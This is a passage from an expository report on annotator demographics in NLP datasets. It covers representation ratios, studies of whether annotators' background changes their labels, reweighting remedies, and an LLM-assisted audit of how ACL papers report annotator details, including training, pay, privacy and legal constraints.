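The control group, who were given a short definition, disagreed as much as the annotators who gave their own views, and on much the same posts. So a task doesn't become prescriptive just because the question sounds official. The annotators of many published datasets probably resemble the control group. For instance, the CrowdFlower workers who labelled Wikipedia comments had one question and a few boxes to tick.

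With detailed guidelines, a different twenty people would probably have produced similar labels, so the make-up of the pool matters less than who wrote the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues point out that guidelines can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in writing them. The pool still matters, because annotators can't apply a rule to a comment they don't understand, and they fall back on their own judgement wherever the guidelines have a gap. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that creators record which guideline each annotator relied on for each item. A user could then see which rules caused the disagreements.

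### Choosing the reference population

For a descriptive task, the annotators can usually be compared with three groups: the people who produced the data, the people who will use the system, and the people it will affect. The choice of group can reverse the result. If 30 per cent of the annotators for a gaming forum's abusive-comment filter are women, women could be over-represented compared with the people who wrote the comments but under-represented compared with the people the filter will affect.

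| Reference population | Women's share of it | Women's share of the pool | Pool share divided by population share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who write the comments | 10% | 30% | 3.0 |
| People who read them | 30% | 30% | 1.0 |
| People whom the abuse targets | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |

The same pool of annotators can have three times too many women, exactly enough or half as many as it should, depending on the group it is compared with. The writers are the best comparison if the main difficulty is recognising in-jokes, the readers if the filter should hide whatever they would rather not see, and the targets if it should protect people from abuse. Some dataset creators have recruited targets as annotators for this reason. Röttger and colleagues cite a project in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them.

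"People affected" can also include groups with conflicting interests. A comment filter affects the people whom comments insult and the people whose harmless comments it deletes, perhaps because the annotators misread their dialect. A user who cares about both kinds of mistake needs to compare the annotators with each group. It's best to choose the population before looking at the figures, since one of the three populations will often make the pool look adequate.

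The population's make-up can be hard to find out. A census covers a country's residents, but no official source counts the people whom a forum's users insult. A rough range is often enough to reveal a gap. If women are between 50 and 70 per cent of the targets, an annotator pool that is 30 per cent women has too few of them.

### The representation ratio

The last column of the table is the representation ratio:

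representation ratio = group's share of the annotator pool / group's share of the reference population

A ratio of 1 means the group has its proportional share, and a ratio below 1 means it has less. Suppose 12 per cent of the people a filter affects are Muslim, and 3 of the 60 annotators are. Muslims then make up 5 per cent of the pool, so the ratio is 0.05 / 0.12, or 0.42.

This gives every annotator equal weight, regardless of how many labels each supplied. If the three Muslim annotators supplied only 1 per cent of the labels, the label-weighted ratio is 0.01 / 0.12, or 0.08. In a dataset of 6,000 labels, they would have supplied an average of 20 each, and the other annotators an average of 104. A user could calculate the unweighted ratio from a data statement that reports the number and religion of annotators, but would also need the number of labels per annotator to calculate the weighted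 one.

A low ratio can arise by chance, so it doesn't prove that the creators recruited unfairly. If they had drawn 60 people at random from a population that is 12 per cent Muslim, the chance of getting three or fewer Muslims would have been about 6 per cent. The gap is just as large if it arose by chance, but the flow count is a better guide than the ratio to its cause.

A ratio above 1 can be deliberate. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, wanted to compare how different groups judge the safety of a chatbot's replies. For DICES-350, they aimed for equal numbers of raters in each of twelve combinations of age group and ethnicity. Black raters make up 22 per cent of the final pool, against about 13 per cent of the American population, a ratio of about 1.7. Including more raters from smaller groups makes the comparison between groups more reliable, but a majority vote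 of all the raters won't give the verdict of a typical American panel.

Ratios can also show how a filter changed the pool of annotators. Aroyo and colleagues give the make-up of both the 123 people they recruited and the 104 whose ratings they kept, so a reader can work out whom the quality checks removed. The checks removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, which lowered the men's share from 50 to 45 per cent, though the men may simply have been more careless.

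None of these figures shows what the missing people would have said, and the few members of a group who did take part are a poor guide. Suppose 70 per cent of Muslim readers would call a certain comment abusive. If all three Muslim annotators label it, there is a 22 per cent chance that most of them will call it acceptable. And if the three seem more lenient than their colleagues across the whole dataset, they may not be typical of Muslim readers.

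### Does background change labels?

A gap in the annotator pool changes the labels only if the missing people would have judged differently. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected a dataset called POPQUORN to find out when judgments differ between demographic groups. They hired 1,484 people through Prolific for four tasks, in samples matched to the American population by sex, age and race.

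In one task, 262 people each rated 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than White annotators, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly. Scores also varied with age, race and education on a reading comprehension task, which has correct answers. Pei and Jurgens note that this pattern mirrors unequal access to education in the United States.

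However, their analysis had no separate baseline for each annotator. When Maurer and colleagues added one to the offensiveness analysis, no effect of background remained significant, although the estimates hardly changed. Black annotators still rated comments about 0.19 points higher than Asian annotators, the comparison group, but the standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from −0.13 to 0.50. Background may still affect these ratings, but 262 people are too few to tell, especially as only 65 of them were not White, according to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025).

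In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked whose views existing labels resemble. They had 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries relabel 600 items, half from Social Chemistry, a dataset about which actions are socially acceptable, and half from Dynahate, a dataset of hate speech. They then correlated each demographic group's average answers with the original labels. The labels in both datasets matched the views of White, college-educated people from English-speaking countries especially well. Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets tend to align with their own annotators, who were mostly White women in both cases.

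Some of these differences may come from the sizes of the groups. On Social Chemistry, the correlation was 0.73 for White volunteers and 0.61 for Black volunteers, but White volunteers supplied about ten ratings per item and Black volunteers about one and a half. An average of so few ratings is noisy, so it will match any set of labels less well. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliable an average is from the number of ratings in it, implies that the correlation for Black volunteers would have been about 0.6 even if their views had fitted the dataset as well as White volunteers' did.

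Group size doesn't fully explain the differences in correlation. Native English speakers had a correlation of 0.76 and other volunteers had 0.62, although the same calculation predicts about 0.70. The smallest groups are the least informative. West and South Asia had the highest correlation of any region on Dynahate, at 0.77, but that figure comes from 21 ratings by people living there. The people who had lived longest in the region supplied 116 ratings, and their correlation was 0.34.

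The design of DICES-350 avoids several of these problems. Every rater judged all 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't come from which conversations they were assigned. Aroyo and colleagues found that some rater characteristics mattered more than others, and that raters in a diverse pool disagreed a great deal. They also compared the crowd's majority verdict with that of safety experts. Using one instead of the other would change the label on 34 per cent of conversations, and in most of those cases the experts judged unsafe a conversation that the crowd judged safe.

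*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) used annotators' demographics to predict their ratings in five datasets. Demographics predicted the DICES ratings only weakly. They did better for toxicity, where age mattered most, and for the politeness of emails, where race mattered most. They were most useful for ratings of how doctors talk to patients.

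### What happens when one group chooses the chatbot

Preference data raises the same question, because the people who compare a model's outputs influence how it behaves for everyone else. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. The rankings varied by region. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and one of Mistral's models ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation may come from differences in topic, since participants chose what to talk about, and Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on only 100 people were noisy.

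They also simulated a small panel choosing one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew panels from a sample of Americans, had each panel pick the model with the highest average rating, and measured how well other people liked that model. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative panels of 100 people. Panels of 100 White people appeared to choose models that suited the population as a whole better than those chosen by representative panels, but their choices left non-White people worse off.

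A company that measured only average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the all-White panel. It would notice the problem only if it knew who was on the panel and measured satisfaction separately for everyone else. Even a perfectly representative panel can't satisfy everyone. When people saw replies from four models, they preferred the most popular model's reply only 45 per cent of the time.

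### Can demographics predict what a person will say?

The strongest evidence against relying on demographics comes from attempts to predict individual labels. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people. To a model that learns each annotator's habits from that person's labels, the researchers added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. This did not significantly improve the model's predictions, and random groups worked about as well as the real ones.

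The ecological fallacy of the title is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Orlikowski and colleagues don't conclude that demographics are useless. Their model already had examples of each person's judgement, so group membership had less to add. They also tested one characteristic at a time, on comments that mostly had nothing to do with the groups.

A later study addressed some of these limits. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on five datasets with 2,614 annotators in all, including DICES-350 and parts of POPQUORN. Giving the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education together slightly improved its predictions of how annotators it had seen in training would label new texts, but an identifier for each annotator helped much more. For annotators it had not seen, adding demographics to the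 text barely improved predictions.

The small gain for known annotators was misleading because it came mainly from people with a combination of characteristics that nobody else in the test data had, so the model could use the combination to identify them. There was no consistent gain for people with common combinations.

These results are compatible with the idea that a gap in the pool can change labels, because two groups can reach different majority labels even when group membership is a poor predictor of any one person's label. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another would call a comment abusive. If you know only which group a person belongs to, your best guess will be right 60 per cent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. Yet by majority vote, a large panel from the first group would almost certainly label the comment abusive, and a large panel from the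 second almost certainly would not.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found something similar in labels of sexism in tweets. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92 per cent of the variation, which left 8 per cent for demographics and everything unexplained. But a Black annotator's odds of labelling a tweet as sexist were 5.5 times a White annotator's. If White annotators were evenly split on a tweet, about 85 per cent of Black annotators would call it sexist. Gender and age made no significant difference. Most tweets were probably clear enough that it didn't matter who labelled them, while the labels on the rest depended on who was in the pool.

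The prediction studies show that a user who finds that a group is missing from the annotators can't recover its judgements by telling a language model to answer as one of its members. Orlikowski and colleagues found that models did poorly at this without training, and that training on real annotators didn't enable them to predict the answers of people outside the training data.

### Experience and attitudes

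Demographics may predict poorly because they are only a substitute for what creators want to know. Aroyo and colleagues describe them as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Santy and colleagues suggest that recording people's attitudes or beliefs may be more reliable.

There is some evidence that annotators' characteristics are related to how they label. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) had people label social media posts about American elections, and measured associations between background and labels with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The strongest association was 0.27, between political ideology and labelling a post as speculation. No association with education was above about 0.13. Maurer and colleagues split the annotators of one dataset into two halves and analysed each separately. The only characteristic with a clear effect of its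 own in both halves was how much importance annotators attached to protecting the vulnerable.

A characteristic's effects can also cancel out across groups. In another dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that older annotators gave lower hate speech ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. If only age were recorded, it could appear to make no difference. Replacing the older liberals with older conservatives would change the labels without changing the pool's age profile. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found only three that recorded annotators' politics.

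Some attitudes are too close to the label to explain much. In a third dataset, the best predictors of a toxicity rating included whether the annotator thought the comment should be removed, which is nearly the same question as whether it is toxic. It would be more useful to know whether annotators have experienced the kind of abuse they are judging, but people with the same experience can still disagree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), for example, is about how attitudes vary within communities towards slurs that some of their members have reclaimed.

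Recruiting people with relevant experience may not be enough if they don't draw on it while they work. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) tests a stage before labelling in which annotators recall and reflect on such experiences. People with and without relevant experience label ambiguous examples of hate speech, and half of them do the exercise first. With 104 people divided among four conditions, the study can only be a first test.

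How much a representational gap matters depends on the task. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that demographics don't consistently explain differences on tasks with little social content, such as judging whether two words are similar in meaning. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study in which LGBTQ annotators and others tended to find content that attacked their own group more toxic. A group's absence is therefore most likely to change the labels on items about that group, which may be a small part of the dataset.

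### What to do about a gap

A user can check whether a gap matters before paying to fix it. Santy and colleagues' method needs only a sample of items and their original labels, so it works even for datasets with no record of annotators. The Lagos newspaper could ask thirty of its readers to label 100 of the comments. If the readers' majority verdicts nearly always matched the existing labels, the editors would have much less reason to worry about the annotator pool. If the differences were mostly in the Pidgin comments, the editors would know to start with those.

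Reweighting is the cheapest remedy. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, borrow it from survey research. They give each annotator a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool, which is the inverse of the representation ratio. They then copy the labels of under-represented annotators until the proportions match the population's.

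Eckman and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets. Half of the imaginary population was more likely to find tweets offensive and half was less likely, but the more sensitive half supplied only three of the nine labels on each tweet. Each of those three labels therefore had twice the weight of a label from the other half, so they copied each one once.

On the unbalanced data, classifiers gave worse estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive, and the estimates worsened as the difference between the two halves grew. Copying the labels made the estimates about as good as those from a representative pool. The usual accuracy score hardly differed between the datasets, so a user who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was much rarer, the method did not help on the full set of tweets, though it showed signs of helping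 on the most disputed ones.

The simulation was favourable to reweighting, because every tweet had three labels from the smaller group and the two halves differed by design. In the example with three Muslim annotators, the label-weighted ratio of 0.08 implies a weight of 12, so a careless click by one of them would count twelve times. If each item has three labels, a group that supplies 1 per cent of all labels can have judged at most 3 per cent of the items. Reweighting cannot add Muslim judgements to the rest. To reweight, a user also needs each annotator's labels and background information.

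Collecting more labels fixes this, but a proportional share may still be too small. Five more Muslim annotators would bring that group to 8 of 65, or 12 per cent. If all eight judged one comment, their answers would estimate the view of Muslims with a margin of error of about 35 percentage points. To reduce that to 10 points, the creators would need nearly 100 Muslim annotators. Röttger and colleagues likewise think that representing the range of beliefs on each item takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds. They mention a study with 641 annotators but only 15 texts.

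Few creators could afford that for a whole dataset, so it makes sense to concentrate on items where the group's judgement is most likely to differ. Maurer and colleagues suggest, for example, that many women from different backgrounds should label comments containing slurs aimed at women, while uncontroversial items may not need extra labels.

A user who can't collect more labels can make narrower claims. A classifier trained on the POPQUORN ratings predicts what American Prolific workers found offensive in 2023, and its developers can describe it that way. Kirk and colleagues are similarly careful about PRISM, whose participants come from 75 countries but are all English-speaking crowdworkers and are disproportionately White, Western and educated. A narrower claim is enough for a research paper, but it doesn't help much if a company then uses the classifier on everyone's comments.

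The remaining option is to reject the dataset, which is the right choice if the missing people have knowledge that the task requires and the user can't hire them. In the first version of the Lagos dataset, none of the 38 annotators was known to understand Nigerian Pidgin. The representation ratio for known Pidgin speakers is zero, so there are no labels from them to give more weight to, and a narrower claim would have to leave out one of the dataset's two languages. The newspaper could still use the comments with new labels from people who can read them.

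## What do dataset creators actually report, and what stops them reporting more?

The British team had recorded its annotators' language proficiency, so the editors of the Lagos newspaper could see that none was known to understand Nigerian Pidgin. Real papers seldom report language proficiency. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 NLP papers and found that the papers reported it for only 24.0 per cent of the tasks and mentioned training for 18.7 per cent. The papers gave some information about where the annotators came from for 90.4 per cent of tasks, though often only that they were crowdworkers.

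### How a model read 1,603 papers

The papers appeared between 2018 and 2025 at the main ACL conferences or in an associated journal. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found them by searching titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "annotator" and "human evaluation". They counted each annotation task separately because a paper may use experts to build a dataset and crowdworkers to judge a model's output, and describe one group much better than the other.

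Twelve people, from master's students to professors, coded 72 tasks in 41 papers by hand, at an estimated cost of €6,300 in staff time. At that rate, coding all 2,667 tasks by hand would have cost about €233,000. The researchers instead gave the full text of each paper to Gemini-3.1-Pro, a Google language model, and told it to fill in 26 categories, most of them from fixed lists of answers. This cost €8,300.

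They tested the model on the 72 tasks that people had coded. At least two people had coded each paper and then settled their disagreements, sometimes with the help of a third. The model gave the same answer as the agreed one 79.9 per cent of the time (Krippendorff's alpha 0.61), while two people working independently matched each other 79.2 per cent of the time (0.59). This comparison slightly favours the model, because an agreed answer should contain fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt. The model matched individual people's original answers 74.8 per cent of the time.

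So the model was roughly as reliable as a person, but the people weren't very reliable either, partly because many papers are vague. Reliability also varied between categories. The model matched the agreed answers on age and gender for about 97 per cent of tasks. On recruitment, it matched them for only 59 per cent, although some of the mismatches may have been between two kinds of annotator, in which case the task would count as reported either way. For the number of items per annotator, alpha was 0.25.

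Papers from 2022 to 2025 gave annotators' ages for 7.3 per cent of tasks. A model that is wrong about 3 per cent of the time could make that figure a few percentage points too high or too low, which is a large error for something so rarely reported, but the true figure would still be low.

### What the papers report

The table compares 766 tasks from the four years before the ACL checklist with 1,901 from the four years that began with its introduction in 2022.

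| Fact | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, in broad categories | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Total number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Items per annotator | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| Guidelines that readers can get | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| A specific rate or amount of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% |
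| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Most of these figures have risen, some a great deal. But in the later period, papers still left out the number of annotators for almost a third of tasks and the number of items per annotator for three quarters of them.

Some of the low figures for age and gender are reasonable, because many tasks, such as marking company names in a news story, probably don't depend much on annotators' ages. Kunilovskaya and colleagues therefore looked separately at papers on subjective and social uses of language, such as hate speech and humour. Those papers gave demographics somewhat more often, but their overall reporting was no better, and fewer than 35 per cent said that annotators were native speakers.

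The purpose of the annotation made more difference. Papers reported more about annotators who helped to build a dataset than about annotators who judged a model's output, even though those judgements often support a paper's main claim that one model is better than another.

The search terms may have made reporting look better than it is, because authors who mention annotation in an abstract probably describe it more fully. The researchers checked this with a random sample of 3,000 papers, of which 1,085 contained human annotation. Where the two samples differed significantly, the difference averaged 5.2 percentage points and reached 18 at most, and neither sample was consistently higher.

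### What counts as reported

The 90.4 per cent figure for recruitment depends on a very low standard for what counts as reported. The model had to choose between crowdworkers, authors, a mixture, some "other" group and "not reported", and its instructions ruled out platform names. A paper that says only "we used crowdworkers" therefore counts the same as one that names the platform, the countries, the dates and the offer. Almost half of all tasks fell into the catch-all "other".

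The figure for expertise is also high, at 86.5 per cent, but this includes the 39.8 per cent of cases where the model classified the task as needing no special knowledge. Papers described the annotators' actual expertise in the other 46.7 per cent.

The model was also instructed to count education as reported whenever a paper called its annotators experts, even if the paper gave no degree or subject. In the later period, it recorded education for 894 tasks (47.0 per cent) and a high level of expertise for 708. If it followed the rule, it recorded education for some other reason in only 186 tasks (9.8 per cent). Some papers presumably did describe their experts' education, so the true share of tasks with reported education lies between 9.8 and 47.0 per cent.

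Pay has a similar problem. Papers reported something about pay for 63.3 per cent of tasks in the later period, but this includes tasks where authors labelled their own data, which the model recorded as unpaid. Papers gave a specific amount for half of the tasks in that 63.3 per cent.

The rules for age and gender were stricter because a paper had to give actual values. Much of the gap between 47.0 per cent for education and 7.3 per cent for age could therefore come from the coding rules rather than from authors being more willing to disclose education. The scheme omits race and ethnicity, although data statements have asked about them since 2018, so the largest audit of annotator reporting has no figure for them.

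To follow reporting over time, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a score:

reporting score = applicable facts that the paper reports / all applicable facts

Ten facts, including recruitment, training, language proficiency, pay and the number of annotators, apply to every task. Age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation count only for subjective tasks, and agreement between annotators doesn't count when each item has only one annotator. A paper that reports nine of 15 applicable facts about a task scores 0.6.

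Every fact has the same weight, so a paper gains as much from stating the number of items as from saying whether annotators could read them. The rule for assigning items doesn't count towards the score. The closest fact is the number of items per annotator, which the researchers leave out of the calculation when a reader could work it out from other figures. But those figures would give only an average, so a paper could leave out that five people did half the work, as they did in the first Lagos dataset, without losing any points.

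### Did the ACL checklist change anything?

To see whether the checklist improved reporting, Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an interrupted time series, a method that extends the trend from before a change and compares it with what happened afterwards. Their model was:

score = a + b × year + c × after + d × (year × after)

Here "after" is 0 for papers published before 2022 and 1 for later ones. The yearly rise before the checklist is b, any sudden jump when it was introduced is c, and the change in the yearly rise afterwards is d. If the checklist worked at once, c would be large, and if it worked gradually, d would be positive.

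Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and modestly in 2022, then rose more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

The checklist may still have had an effect. The data cover only four years on each side of the change, so the earlier trend rests on few points, and it might have levelled off even without the checklist. Reporting of some facts had little room to improve, since papers already gave a recruitment category for 87 per cent of tasks before 2022. The change also has no single date, because the conferences adopted the checklist and their new reviewing system at different times. NeurIPS had introduced a similar checklist in 2021, and many authors submit to both communities, so some of the effect may have come early and been counted in the earlier trend.

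There is also no comparison group of similar conferences that never had a checklist. The closest substitute is a comparison between venues. EMNLP had fairly high scores throughout, while ACL and NAACL started lower and caught up. After 2022 all three levelled off at about the same score, which Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest may mean that the checklist made practice more uniform.

They could rule out the explanation that papers in which people judge a model's output had lowered the average. These papers report less and became much more common after 2022, but scores for dataset-building tasks flattened at the same time.

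A single score may also hide changes in how often papers report the facts that the checklist covers. Between the two periods, papers became about twice as likely to make their guidelines available, and the share of tasks with some information on pay rose from 37.5 to 63.3 per cent. Both topics are on the checklist. Papers reported the number of annotators per item and the filtering of labels less often than before, and neither is on the checklist. But reporting of training and the total number of annotators rose sharply, and these aren't on the checklist either, so the changes aren't clear evidence of a checklist effect.

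Authors could also comply without improving their papers, by answering "no" and giving a reason. The audit therefore tests a fairly weak requirement, and a rule that made authors state certain facts might have improved the papers more.

### What other audits found

*Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and smaller audit, examined papers that trained classifiers on tweets. Seventy-four of these papers used new human labels. Of those 74, 18 didn't say who the annotators were, and none of the 11 that used crowdworkers mentioned pay.

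A follow-up study, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021), examined 200 machine learning papers drawn at random from across the sciences. Of the 45 with new human labels, 19 gave no information about who supplied them. None of the 45 reported paying an annotator. Fourteen mentioned pay, but in ten of those the annotators were the paper's authors and in the other four they were unpaid. Another 39 papers, from a wider group that had built classifiers, did not state whether people or software had done the labelling, and the auditors had to assume it was people.

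In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) looked at 591 papers that introduced text datasets, about 300 of which involved human annotators. In 52 per cent of those, they found nothing about how the creators had screened, trained, debriefed or motivated annotators. Of the papers that had to combine several labels into one, 46 per cent didn't explain how. These were mostly recent and fairly popular datasets from leading venues, so reporting on obscure ones may well be worse.

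| Audit | Sample with human annotators | Says who labelled | Mentions training | Mentions pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues (2019) | 74 papers on classifying tweets | 76% | 15% | None of the 11 that used crowdworkers |
| Geiger and colleagues (2021) | 45 papers from across the sciences | 58% | 16% | 31% |
| Klie and colleagues | About 300 papers introducing text datasets | No comparable figure | 18% | No comparable figure |
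| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | 2,667 tasks in NLP papers | 90% | 19% | 56% |

The figures for how often datasets report who labelled them and what the pay was vary widely, as one would expect from different fields, years and definitions. But four audits with different samples and coders all found training reported in 15 to 19 per cent of cases, so a fluke or coding error in any one of them is less of a concern.

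Two further studies show that reporting rates depend on the type of dataset and on the question. *Web(er) of Hate* covers 135 hate speech datasets, 78 of which came with no annotator demographics. Age and gender were each available for 33 datasets (24 per cent). That is about three times the rate among recent NLP papers, perhaps because people who study hate speech expect annotators' background to matter. In their study of datasets with human voices, Hutiri and colleagues counted a topic as covered if the documentation met any one of its indicators. Even so, only just over half of the crowdsourced datasets mentioned compensation.

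All these audits measure what readers found. In the 2021 study, the coders all initially gave the same answer only 48 per cent of the time, and they usually disagreed because one had spotted a detail the others had missed. Information marked "not reported" is therefore sometimes present but overlooked, though a detail that several trained readers miss isn't much use to an ordinary reader. Creators may also have done things they didn't think worth reporting, such as training annotators for a week.

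### Facts that get lost on the way

None of the audits asked authors why they had left information out, so we have to judge the possible reasons by how well they fit the pattern of what is missing.

Sometimes the person writing the document never had the information. In *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets*, Costa-jussà, Creus and colleagues (2020) wanted machine translation researchers to write datasheets for popular datasets that other people had made. They wrote two themselves, one for Europarl, which comes from European Parliament proceedings, and one for a collection of news commentary. They removed the question about who collected the data and how those people were paid from their template, along with every question about labelling, reasoning that someone who hadn't created the dataset would rarely know the answers. Writers could still add whatever they knew.

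Leaving out the question of who paid made the form easier for volunteers to finish, but it also hid the fact that the information was missing. An entry such as "paid by: unknown" would have shown readers the gap. The rule for data statements would have kept that entry, because it requires authors to record what they don't know.

This kind of loss explains very well why details about old datasets go unreported. It explains less about new papers, whose authors usually organised the annotation themselves a few months earlier. Even they may have lost some details if, say, the student who dealt with the annotators has left. The remedy is to record these details during the work, as the designers of datasheets and data statements recommend.

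Working through a vendor can also limit what dataset creators know about their annotators. Some of the practitioners whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed couldn't see how their annotators had been hired. A vendor may treat its workforce and methods as trade secrets, or its contract may forbid it to discuss a client's project. Outsiders have even less information. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a workers' union and the organisation PersonalData.IO mapped the companies involved as part of a seven-month project. They relied on what the members knew about each company, probably because public records weren't good enough.

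Workers often know things that the client doesn't, and a form that only the client fills in will leave these out. For *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) spent two and a half years studying this problem, through 33 interviews and five design workshops, with data workers at two companies in Argentina and Bulgaria that collect and label data for clients. They argue that documentation should describe how people produced the data as well as the dataset itself, and that its design should start from the workers' needs. They recommend a record with a fixed core that workers, managers and clients can each use in their own way, because each group uses documents for different purposes. A worker might want to know what a task is for and where to report an unclear instruction, while a client might want proof of quality. A page that records the instructions and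 later changes to them could serve both.

Vendor secrecy explains gaps in companies' reporting better than it explains gaps in academic papers. Many academics label data themselves or ask students and colleagues to do it, so no vendor is involved. Creators who do use a vendor can still name it and say that it declined to answer their questions.

### Time and money

Documentation takes work, but most of the missing facts are cheap to collect. Suppose the British team asks each of the 120 annotators in the relabelled Lagos dataset five questions about their background. If each person takes two minutes to answer, the survey takes four hours in total and costs £56 at £14 an hour. If each label takes 20 seconds, the 6,000 labels cost about £470 at the same rate. The survey would add a noticeable but not prohibitive 12 per cent to the bill. That share would shrink if each person labelled more comments.

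The number of labels per annotator is even easier to report. Dataset creators already have a file showing who labelled what, because they needed it to pay people and measure agreement, and a spreadsheet can count each person's labels in seconds. Yet authors gave this figure for only a quarter of recent tasks.

Lack of space is a weaker reason for leaving out details than it used to be. In the 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues, journal articles reported more of the information the auditors looked for than conference papers did, with average scores of 0.53 and 0.31 out of 1. The auditors suggest this is because conference papers are shorter and go through only one round of review. But the papers in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit averaged 17 pages, so most must have had appendices with room for another paragraph.

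The remaining obstacle is limited attention. Somebody has to think of the question before the annotators disperse, and a researcher rushing to meet a deadline will put off anything that reviewers don't insist on. This fits the finding that authors report less when annotators judge a model's output. Describing those annotators takes no more effort than describing people who build a dataset, but they are less central to what the authors see as their contribution.

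### Small pools and privacy

Privacy is a serious reason to withhold some facts. The 14 annotators of Haber and colleagues' well-reported dataset described their ethnicity in their own words, and five of the published descriptions apply to only one person each. A former colleague who knew that someone from a particular island had worked on the project could probably identify that person's entry.

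The colleague wouldn't learn much from separate totals, since the paper doesn't connect ethnicity to age, gender or labels. Linking these facts increases the danger. If Haber and colleagues had attached ethnicity to the identifiers in their label file, anyone who recognised a person could have read all of that person's judgements about which comments were attacks. That could do real harm where the comments concern religion or politics.

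Demographic details are most likely to identify annotators in the smallest groups. Suppose the British team publishes each annotator's gender and one of five age bands, giving ten possible combinations. The 106 annotators in Britain would average nearly 11 per combination, but the 14 in Nigeria would average 1.4, so several of them would probably be the only annotator there with their combination. The labels from Nigeria are also the ones the newspaper's editors most want to examine.

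Creators can reduce the risk by using broader bands, writing "fewer than five" instead of an exact number, telling annotators in advance what will be published, or restricting access to the detailed file. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) describes a collection of sentences about autism that had nine annotators. The collection comes with guidelines for responsible use that cover access, security and how to request approval. Restricting access protects people only if somebody reads the requests, which adds work that a small team may not be able to keep up for years.

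However, a creator who hired 500 crowdworkers could still publish their ages in ten-year bands. Privacy also does not explain why papers omit the number of annotators or what training they had.

### Law and categories

Data protection law makes some questions harder to ask annotators. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to information about ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. Organisations may process it only under certain conditions, such as with the person's explicit consent. Age, gender and native language don't get this special protection, but they are still personal data when a creator can link them to a person. The regulation doesn't apply to truly anonymous information, which can include totals for a large pool of annotators.

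The law doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because it can't explain why papers so rarely report age, which it doesn't specially protect. In the later period, papers reported age for only 138 of 1,901 tasks (7.3 per cent). They reported political orientation, which is specially protected, for only 14, but authors may simply have thought it irrelevant to most tasks. The law may still discourage people who don't know exactly what it permits and find it safer not to ask. Kunilovskaya and colleagues themselves warn that demands for better reporting shouldn't push authors into collecting sensitive information they don't need.

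Choosing categories is another difficulty, especially for ethnicity. A list designed for the American census would put nearly all of Haber and colleagues' annotators in one category. Letting them use their own words produced more informative answers, but the answers aren't comparable. Two people wrote "Asian", which is also true of most of the others, some named an ethnic group, and others named an island. A user can't calculate a representation ratio from these answers without guessing which group each person belongs to.

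Creators could ask a second, closed question with categories from each annotator's own country and publish both sets of answers. Those categories would work within a country, but they would give no common scale for comparing a dataset from Indonesia with one from Brazil. Gender and education are also hard to compare across countries, though less so. Age poses almost no such difficulty, yet papers report it slightly less often than gender.

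### The gaps that remain

Secrecy, law and awkward categories do not explain some of the most common omissions. Dataset creators could write "we trained the annotators for an hour on 50 practice items", or state that all 30 annotators speak the language of the texts, without identifying anyone or breaking a rule. Annotators' training, their language and the number of labels per person are among the most useful facts for deciding whether to trust a dataset, but authors omit each of them for roughly three quarters or more of recent tasks.

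The most likely explanation is that authors don't expect anyone to ask for the missing facts. They do report the number of items for 86 per cent of tasks, and reviewers have long treated a dataset's size as a sign of its value. Authors have recently begun to publish guidelines and pay rates more often, which suggests that reporting habits can change within a few years. They will have less reason to report the other missing facts if the people who choose datasets never look for them.

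## What must AI companies disclose about annotators, and what do they disclose?

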